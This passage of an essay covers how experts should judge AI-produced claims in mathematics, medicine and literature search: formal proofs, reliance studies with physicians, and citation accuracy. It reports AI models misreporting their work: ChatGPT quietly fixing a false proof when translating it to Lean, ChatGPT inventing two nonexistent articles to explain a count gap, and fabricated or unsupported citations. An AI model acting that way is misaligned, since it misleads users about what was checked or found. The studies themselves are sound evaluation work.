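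The three reviewers don't appear to have published a verdict since then. Papers from November 2026 differ in how they describe the result. Brunner and colleagues, who call themselves the MIT Hardness Group, write plainly that ETH is false. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) says that the two companies announced algorithms "thereby refuting" it. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) says only that the companies' preprints "claim to refute" it, and *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) refers to "reported" algorithms. So specialists are already building on the refutation, though some word their papers so that nothing in them depends on it.

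I think a reviewer could reasonably have accepted by then that ETH was false, even before people had finished reading the written proofs. Nobody had ever proved ETH, and years of failing to find an algorithm can't outweigh a correct proof that one exists. The remaining risk was that the Lean theorem wasn't the statement everyone took it to be, and checking that takes far less work than checking the whole argument.

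### Why the old evidence misled

The new algorithms also explain how so many capable people could have been wrong. Brunner and colleagues give the running time, for any fixed number of variables per condition, as

2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The factor log log n / √(log n) eventually shrinks towards zero, which is enough to refute ETH, but it does so very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is about 0.97 for a million variables and still about 0.16 for 2^6000 variables.

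Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, uses a simplified model to calculate that Anthropic's algorithm and a whole class of related ones can't beat existing methods on general 3SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables. The observable universe contains only around 2^266 atoms, so running programs on real problems could never have revealed an algorithm of this kind. Decades of such experience would have looked the same whether ETH was true or false. That experience therefore fails the test of whether the evidence would have shown the effect, much like the insensitive mouse experiments.

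Theorists' failure to find such an algorithm was better evidence, because they could have discovered one with pencil and paper. But the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried, and people who believe a hypothesis have less reason to spend years attacking it.

The experts were wrong about less than the headlines suggested. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told *WIRED* that around 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, NDTV reports. But Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on ETH still hold, with slightly weaker numbers, under an older assumption proposed by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt in 1990. That assumption is equivalent to saying that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3SAT in O(2^(n^(1−ε))) time. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because they don't reduce the exponent by a factor of n^ε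 for any fixed ε > 0.

Some results do lose precision. ETH implied that a problem about finding a connected group in a *k*-by-*k* grid of points has no algorithm that runs in 2^O(k) time, even allowing for extra time that grows modestly with the length of the input. The older, weaker assumption doesn't rule out such an algorithm. But what experts had learned about the difficulty of 3SAT mostly supported that weaker assumption all along. A refutation of an expert's exact claim can leave most of her evidence valid, so discarding all of it would be an overreaction.

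### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean, a proof checker, checks whether a proof establishes the theorem that someone typed in, but not whether that theorem is the one people care about. In November 2025, the company Harmonic said that its AI system Aristotle had solved problem 124 on a list of open questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a proof checker accepted the result. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, then pointed out that there were two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. Spektrum's *KI soll erneut ein jahrzehntealtes Mathe-Rätsel geknackt haben* (2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had discussed the problem in three papers but left out an important condition in two of them, which made it follow from a known result. The proof was correct, but a reviewer who thought the original problem was hard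 had no reason to change her mind.

A formal proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. Scientific American said that the proof's certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That is fair for the theorem, but the certification doesn't cover every line of the paper.

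Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a solution using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean results need five, which makes them weaker. The code's bound on the effect of pressure also includes an extra quantity and comes from a different argument, so the paper's bound does not follow directly from the code's.

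A simpler example from the same study shows how this can happen. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. A user who saw only that acceptance might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

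Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result is about all possible texts, so a specialist can still compare one lemma with one piece of code, but she does have to make the comparison. A referee who is asked only whether solutions can blow up can rely on the Lean code. If she wants to use the lemma in her own work, she needs to check the written proof or use the weaker version from the code.

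Reviewers should be more cautious about results without a formal proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, according to Enter.co, and Geekweek describes them as hard to read. If a reviewer receives one without a Lean proof, she shouldn't trust it on the strength of the company's verified results. Those results are evidence that OpenAI's models can produce correct proofs, but Lean has not checked this manuscript.

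### The Riemann hypothesis claim

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, but they had reason to doubt the proof because 167 years of attempts had failed.

Alpöge published a four-page note, not a conventional paper, with a link to about 17 million lines of Lean code. He admitted to only a limited mastery of some of the mathematics, as International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports. A referee ordinarily has good reason to doubt a proof if its author can't explain parts of it. But if Lean has checked the steps, the proof no longer depends on how well its author understands them.

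James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, thought the proof was 98 to 99% likely to be correct, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). He cautioned that someone still had to confirm that the code proved the intended hypothesis. His caution was justified, given what had happened with Erdős problem 124.

The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, jointly certified both the theorem's statement and its proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and that separate proof checkers then validated the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the check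 independently, according to CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol*. These checks dealt with the doubt Maynard had raised without requiring anyone to trust Claude or Alpöge.

They didn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. As of early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem. A mathematician can reasonably accept the result without being able to teach the argument or adapt it to another problem.

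Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. The certification reportedly applies only to the classical version, so a number theorist who needs the generalised one should wait until someone has also checked that its formal statement is right.

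## How well experts weigh AI claims in practice

Whether the biologist should trust her own judgment over a tool's depends partly on how well experts can tell which is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect AI advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. If experts mostly under-rely, they would do better to defer more often, but if they mostly over-rely, they have more reason to withhold credit from a claim until they have checked it.

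### Measuring the weight of advice

Psychologists often study this with a judge–advisor design. A participant, called the judge, makes an estimate, sees someone else's advice and then gives a final estimate. The "weight on advice" measures how far she moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a reviewer estimates that 10% of patients respond to a drug. An AI tool's estimate is 50%, and she revises hers to 20%. She has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points between the two estimates, so her weight on advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool's estimate, and 1 means she adopted it.

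This doesn't show whether she moved far enough. If neither source is biased and their errors are independent, the most accurate average gives the advice a weight of

s² / (s² + t²)

where *s* is the standard deviation of her errors and *t* is the standard deviation of the tool's. The ideal weight is 0.5 if she and the tool are equally accurate, 0.8 if her errors are typically twice as large as the tool's, and 0.2 if they are half as large. A weight of 0.25 would therefore be about right for a very good expert and much too low for a poor one.

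When the answers are categories instead of numbers, researchers can measure how often people switch to the advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the "switch fraction". Researchers also need to know which advice was correct to tell over-reliance from under-reliance.

### Experts who discounted good advice

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported a set of judge–advisor experiments in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. But national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and this made their forecasts less accurate.

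In 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported an experiment in which professional radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The predictions didn't reliably improve the radiologists' diagnoses. The researchers compared the radiologists' probabilities with a Bayesian benchmark, the probabilities they would have reached by correctly combining their own information with the AI's. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and they also treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. Telling them to trust the AI more would have addressed only the first of these mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct both, it would usually be better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have them work together.

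An early trial with a language model had a similar result. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who used GPT-4 may have dismissed good suggestions, but they may also have written poor prompts.

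*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that experts tend to under-rely on AI advice, while novices tend to over-rely on it. Experiments that deliberately include wrong advice show that experts both under-rely and over-rely on AI.

### Doctors given right and wrong answers

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and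 45.5%, so even they were wrong more often than not after a wrong suggestion.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Some of the gap may also reflect good advice that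 only the other group received.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both kinds of error. They asked 46 physicians each to answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After answering each question, the physicians saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts and cites passages from them. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

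In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of these (64.3%). In another 48, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physicians kept their own answer in 31 (64.6%). They were about equally good at accepting correct advice and resisting incorrect advice. But because CORA was usually right, they made more errors by rejecting correct advice (61) than by following incorrect advice (17).

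These figures support the track-record argument for deference. CORA was right in 78% of the disagreements in which one side had the correct answer. If the physicians had always adopted its answer, they would have been right 87.5% of the time, compared with the 82.6% they achieved by deciding case by case. If they had always known whom to believe, they would have been right 94% of the time.

The result would be very different with a tool that was usually wrong when it disagreed with an expert. The table shows how often experts would be right in such disagreements if they accepted correct advice and resisted incorrect advice as often as these physicians did.

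| Share of disagreements in which the tool is right | Always adopt the tool's answer | Always keep one's own answer | Choose as well as these physicians did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 78% | 22% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 64% |
| 7% | 7% | 93% | 65% |

Choosing case by case is better than either fixed rule only if the tool is right in about 36% to 64% of disagreements. The bottom row is close to the biologist's situation because she gave the causal claim a 6.6% probability after reading the report. If she were no better than these physicians at telling good advice from bad, she would do best to reject all such claims unless a strong check supported them.

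The biologist may well be better at it, though. Experts would probably resist a tool more if they knew it was usually wrong. The physicians also answered exam-style questions from the same written information as CORA, whereas the biologist has experimental results that her tool didn't have.

### Whether evidence and explanations help

When physicians thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer, they adopted 76.9% of its correct answers, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But seemingly supportive citations also made physicians more likely to give up their own correct answers when CORA was wrong. They kept their correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support CORA, compared with 23 of 25 where none did.

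In the same data, an apparently supportive citation was only weak evidence that CORA was right. Among the disagreements in which one side was right, physicians saw a supportive citation in 71% of the cases where CORA was right (121 of 171) and in 48% of the cases where it was wrong (23 of 48). The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, so such a citation should have made them only slightly more willing to switch. Instead, they gave up their own answer in about three-quarters of the disagreements with such a citation and only a quarter of those without one. They were also too sceptical when they saw no supportive citation, since CORA was still right in two-thirds of those disagreements.

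The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's answer. But the suggested explanation is plausible. A passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians didn't reliably notice the difference. Similarly, a paper showing that patients have more of a certain protein could seem to support the claim that the protein causes their disease.

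*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) studied 208 lay people who assessed factual claims with an AI system's help. For each of eight claims, participants saw a true-or-false verdict, could open the two documents behind it, and then chose to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was right about half the claims. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage for its certainty.

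Participants used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often they relied on the AI. Only 55% to 57% of people who received explanations opened all the evidence documents, compared with 83% of those who did not.

Participants named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else. Warren and colleagues think that access to evidence helped participants judge the AI. They may be right, but every group had that access, so the experiment doesn't show how participants would have done without it. It does suggest that placing the documents beside the verdict encourages people to read them. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, while in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Reading the documents also carried risks, because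 they didn't name their sources and some participants took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

Explanations have had mixed results elsewhere. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm. *First Impressions* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance on AI in predicting diabetes. The reflection may matter more than the explanation, since reflection makes people do some of the reasoning themselves.

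### Scientists judging ideas about their own papers

A reviewer who works on the same question as the tool knows a lot about it, but she may also want her own answer to be right. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, surveyed 6,749 scientists in this position. They gave language models the background and research question from each scientist's recent paper, withheld the scientist's hypotheses, and asked the models to propose their own. The scientists rated up to five of these proposals for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them.

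Scientists rated proposals that resembled their own hypotheses as less novel but more probable, and were more willing to adopt them. This may reflect knowledge rather than bias, because someone who has spent years testing an idea may have good evidence that similar ideas are true. But the scientists also favoured similar proposals over others they had rated equally novel, feasible and probable, which is harder to explain by evidence.

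Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to adopt the AI's proposals, although they didn't rate the proposals' quality any lower. They may have been prejudiced against AI, or they may have had enough projects already. Nobody tested whether the proposals were true, so the survey can't show which group judged them better.

The survey still gives the biologist reason for caution. If a tool proposed a mechanism close to one she already believed in, she would probably find it more convincing than an equally well-supported rival. She should therefore check reports that support her views as carefully as reports that contradict them.

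### Authors as reviewers of AI research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two machine-learning papers that weren't yet public and asked them to write papers of their own. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and separate computing resources for experiments. The original papers' authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

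The authors were hardly neutral, since they knew that AI had written the papers and had already spent months on their own answers to the same questions. The reviewers quoted in the study are also among its co-authors. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that unblinded reviewing is a problem and disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence.

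But the reviewers gave reasons that other people can assess. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in a model's data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method could work. The reviewer called this "proof by example", and the conclusion doesn't follow regardless of which approach he prefers. Both papers also ran over the conference's nine-page limit.

The reviewers were still impressed by the agents' literature reviews and engineering, and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. A second attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had many of the same faults.

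AI reviewers also raised many of the same criticisms as the authors. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance, although one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Because the AI reviewers had no competing paper to defend, their agreement gives the authors' criticisms some support. It is little evidence of whether AI reviewers can recognise good work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have rejected them.

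Blind review by other specialists would remove some of the authors' possible bias, but reviewers often disagree with each other. Kirgis and colleagues report that when the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Bao and colleagues analyzed 26,731 conference submissions and found that reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better only 61% of the time.

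An expert whose work an AI report contradicts is well placed to find errors in it, but a poor choice as its only judge. An editor could ask her to identify specific errors, then ask a specialist with no competing result to check them. If she said the code matched patients to the wrong measurements and the second specialist found the same fault, her objection would count for a lot. It should count for much less if she says only that she finds the report unconvincing, especially when her own paper is at stake.

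### Testing some simple remedies

A reviewer who writes down her own judgment before reading the tool's can see later how much her judgment has changed, but she can still change a correct answer to a wrong one. All the physicians in the CORA study answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see an analysis by a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first averaged 85% and those who saw it second averaged 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average without AI was 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

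This doesn't mean a reviewer should read the tool's answer first. The AI alone averaged 87%, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. Following a tool more closely would lower their scores if it were usually wrong when it contradicted an expert. Even with this fairly accurate AI, physicians who had answered first did worse on the diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases after seeing its answer.

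The trial gives a reviewer a stronger reason to keep her judgment out of the prompt. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases to see whether the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of the cases where the physician had answered first and entered those diagnoses, but in only 3% of the cases where the AI had gone first. The physicians who answered first may have taken the AI's agreement as confirmation when it partly repeated what they had entered. The biologist could ask the tool for its conclusion first, then give it her null results and ask again, so that she at least knows what it concluded without her influence.

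Warnings about specific outputs look more promising than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average assessment of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

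The physicians received the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so the trial can't show which helped. The ratings may also have worked unusually well because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. Other models might detect a planted error but miss the errors ChatGPT makes on its own, because they might share the weaknesses that cause them.

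## Checks on claims from literature search

The biologist's report cites a dozen papers, and she can look up every one. What she should look for depends on which of the tool's claims she is checking. The claim might be that a particular paper found more of the protein in patients than in healthy people, that the literature as a whole shows the protein causes the disease, that an earlier study already settled the question, or that nobody has published on it.

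A reviewer can test a claim about one paper by reading that paper. A claim about the whole literature can be false even if the tool describes every paper correctly, because it may have missed studies with contrary results. The tool needs only one paper to show that someone has already answered a question, but that paper has to answer the same question, not an easier one. A single paper can also refute the claim that nobody has published on a subject, though no search can prove that claim.

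### How often the references are wrong

Recent tools rarely invent references when a user asks for a short list. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues asked three chatbots with web search questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews, which try to find every eligible study of a medical question (*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, 2026). Of the about 7,700 citations the chatbots gave, only 23 matched no real publication, all of them from Claude Sonnet 5. Another 3% had a wrong author, year or other detail but still led to a real study.

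Longer lists of AI-generated references are more likely to include invented ones. Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, asked ChatGPT-5 for ten references at a time on topics in cardiology and found that none were invented. When they then asked for as many clinical studies as a systematic review of each topic had included (up to 22), ChatGPT-5 invented 10 of the 59 references it gave, all after the eleventh on a list. Nine of the invented references were on an emerging topic, where it may have run out of real studies to cite.

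*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web links from ten somewhat older systems. Between 3% and 13% of the links probably never existed, because they didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. The rate was 10.7% across the two deep-research agents, which run many searches before writing a long report, and 4.8% for the models that search more briefly. But one of the two agents had a rate of only 3.5%.

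A real reference that doesn't support its sentence is a much more common problem than a made-up reference. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports and compared each cited claim with its source. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

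These figures may be too harsh. A language model judged the claims, although people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments to calibrate it. The test also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the source may not have been meant to support. But other measurements also found many errors. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support in their sources. Experts judged 82.1% of Kosmos's literature statements accurate, which suggests a similar problem, though the test was different. Even at the best rate Onweller and colleagues found, about three of the dozen citations in the biologist's report wouldn't support its claims.

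### How much the searches miss

To measure coverage, researchers take the studies that experts included in a review and count how many the tool finds. Liu and colleagues did this with their Cochrane reviews, and Di Febo and colleagues with one systematic review for each of their four topics. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, tested the search tool Elicit against four medical and public health reviews. Outside medicine, *TaxoBench* (2026) compares research agents' results with the papers that experts cited. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) instead uses a language model only to write the query for a database search.

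| Search | Compared with | Share of studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit, early 2025 (Lau and Golder) | Four evidence reviews | 39.5% |
| ChatGPT-5 (Di Febo and colleagues) | Four cardiology reviews | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 (Liu and colleagues) | 20 Cochrane reviews | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Liu and colleagues) | The same 20 reviews | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Liu and colleagues) | The same 20 reviews | 17.3% |
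| Best research agent (*TaxoBench*) | Papers cited by experts | 21%, or 25% in a retest with newer agents |
| Database queries written by a language model (*Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*) | 81 systematic reviews | 87% |

The last row isn't a like-for-like comparison, because a database query can return thousands of papers that someone then has to screen. Liu and colleagues tested the ordinary chat versions of the three systems, not the deep-research modes.

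Repeating an AI literature search finds more studies but can still miss many. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes nine runs of three deep-research tools that returned 157 papers between them. Only three papers appeared in every run. Liu and colleagues collected 36 answers to each of their questions, and the 36 answers combined still missed 26% of the studies.

Elicit failed to find 91 studies, but 76 of them were in the index it searches, so gaps in its database don't explain most of its misses. It also found 11 eligible studies that the original reviewers had missed, several of them in journals that the big medical databases don't cover. A reviewer who knows a literature well should therefore take unfamiliar papers on a tool's list seriously. If a paper they know is missing, they shouldn't assume that the tool screened it out, because the search may not have found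 it.

### Checking the references

The quickest check is to confirm that each reference exists. A program can look up the DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper, and compare the cited title, authors and year with the official record. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests links, and the share of dead links in the models' answers fell below 1%. Such programs need a third category besides "real" and "invented" because some publishers block automated visitors. In a sample of links that Rao's program couldn't classify, 89% were live or blocked.

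People often don't check that cited works exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 probably invented references that GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, found in 53 papers accepted by the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. Invented references are also becoming more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites an audit in *The Lancet* that found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

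*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that four large collections of papers gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. When biology preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of their invented references remained. A search tool that reads these papers can pick up a false reference that it didn't invent. The study also counted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. This keeps the estimate cautious, but an invented title that several authors had copied would pass. The biologist should therefore open the cited paper, not just confirm that its title appears somewhere.

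Once a reviewer has the paper, she needs to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. If the tool quotes the paper, a program can confirm that the quoted words are there, but deciding what they support takes judgement. The words might come from the introduction and describe someone else's result, or they might report only an association where the tool has written "causes". She can start with the two or three sentences that the report's conclusion depends on.

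### Asking a second language model

The biologist could give this work to another language model, but its verdicts would also need checking. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers examined 80 claims with their citations. They agreed with a language model 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim, and 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported the claim. These figures rose to 81% and 75% when one system, whose claims were hard to interpret, was excluded.

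The second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Both may have learned from similar text to treat "associated with" as "causes". Suppose 20 of 100 citations don't support their sentences. A second model that catches 80% of these errors would leave 4. If it tends to misread papers in the same way as the first and catches only 30%, it would leave 14, and each would appear verified.

The second model is more useful if it sees the paper but not the first model's sentence, and answers narrow questions such as what the study measured, in whom, and what it found. The biologist can then compare its answers with the report herself. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-4 Turbo answered eight set questions about journal articles with 86% to 98% accuracy.

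Asking the tool that ran a search to explain gaps in its results can introduce new errors. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, ChatGPT gave a count of 13 eligible articles on dental implants, but its table contained only 11. When the researchers asked about the missing articles, ChatGPT generated two that do not exist.

### From the paper to the evidence

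A cited paper can exist and support the sentence that cites it even though its publisher has withdrawn it. A program can look for a retraction notice, but finding none proves little about the paper's quality, because many flawed papers are never retracted. A specialist has to judge whether later work has superseded the paper. Language models are a poor choice for checks that follow a fixed rule. In one of their reviews, Lau and Golder told Elicit to accept only studies published since 2015, and it accepted nine older ones. Ordinary software that compares two dates would have avoided this.

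So the biologist still has to ask whether the study's methods support its conclusion. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the chatbots cited 143 studies that the Cochrane reviewers had rejected, including 37 for their design, for example because patients weren't randomly assigned to treatments, and 28 because the comparison group was missing or unsuitable. The chatbots weren't necessarily wrong to cite these studies, since their instructions didn't include the reviewers' criteria. But a reader who only counted citations would give them the same weight as good trials. Software can find the word "randomised" in an abstract, but it takes expertise to see that a study of patients who were already ill can't show whether the protein or the disease came first.

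Even a dozen sound papers can mislead if the tool left out the ones that disagree with them. The chatbots tended to miss small studies, and each doubling of a study's sample size raised the odds that they found it by 50%. Large studies usually deserve more weight, but the chatbots could easily miss a small, careful null result like the biologist's. A tool may also find a contrary paper and then leave it out of its report. *DRBench Pro* (2026) reports that the best of seven models carried only 65.6% of the relevant knowledge it had retrieved into its report.

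Language models may also soften the disagreement they include. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compares sentences in which scientists cite other work with versions that language models rewrote. In a sample that three people labelled, the share of sentences that contrasted the cited work with something else fell from 26% to 18% after rewriting, while the share that used it as support rose from 37% to 55%.

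The biologist can ask the tool for every paper it retrieved, not only those it cited. She can also search a database herself for studies that found no link, perhaps by correcting a query that a language model drafted. A good contrary study would be a rebutting defeater, meaning evidence against the claim itself, whereas a bad citation only removes some of the report's support. Neither step will find unpublished results, which may include her own.

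The reviewer also has to find out whether the papers are separate evidence. One of the Cochrane reviews that Lau and Golder used drew on 41 publications that described only 35 studies. Suppose four papers each report a link, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own. Four independent studies would together raise the claim's probability from 1% to 45%, but four analyses of the same patients, done the same way, would raise it only to about 3%.

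Software can catch some of this overlap by matching trial registration numbers or the names of public datasets. Otherwise someone has to compare where and when each group recruited its patients. The biologist should also check whether any of the dozen papers used the public genetic dataset that the tool analysed. If several did, the literature and the new analysis are partly the same evidence, and an error in that dataset could affect both.

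### The Erdős problems listed as open

In October 2025, a literature search by GPT-5 found published solutions to ten of Paul Erdős's problems that an expert, Thomas Bloom, listed as open on his website, which showed that his list was out of date. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, misreported this in a post he later deleted, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten Erdős problems that nobody had solved before and had made progress on another eleven. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", The Decoder reports. On his site, "open" meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution.

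Suppose a mathematician had received one of GPT-5's results, an old paper with a note that it solved a problem listed as open on an expert's website. The listing would have been weak grounds for rejecting the result, because it recorded only what one well-informed person had come across. If a solution had appeared in an obscure journal or used different terms, the problem would still have been listed as open. The Decoder notes that GPT-5 is especially useful for this kind of search, where papers are scattered and terminology varies.

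Reading the old paper would have settled both questions. If it proved the statement Erdős had posed, the problem had been solved before GPT-5 found the solution, so both the listing and Weil's announcement were wrong. In that case, the mathematician should have accepted the tool's claim that the question already had an answer and rejected the company's claim that the answer was new.

The phrase "found solutions" can mean solving a problem or locating a solution that was already published. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck used the phrase although he knew what GPT-5 had done. Checking the mathematics wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because a proof checker such as Lean could have confirmed that a solution was correct, but not who had found it first.

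Reading the paper leaves some doubts. An old proof may contain an error that nobody noticed because few people read it. The paper may also solve a different version of the problem, as Harmonic's system did a month later with problem 124.

### Claims of novelty

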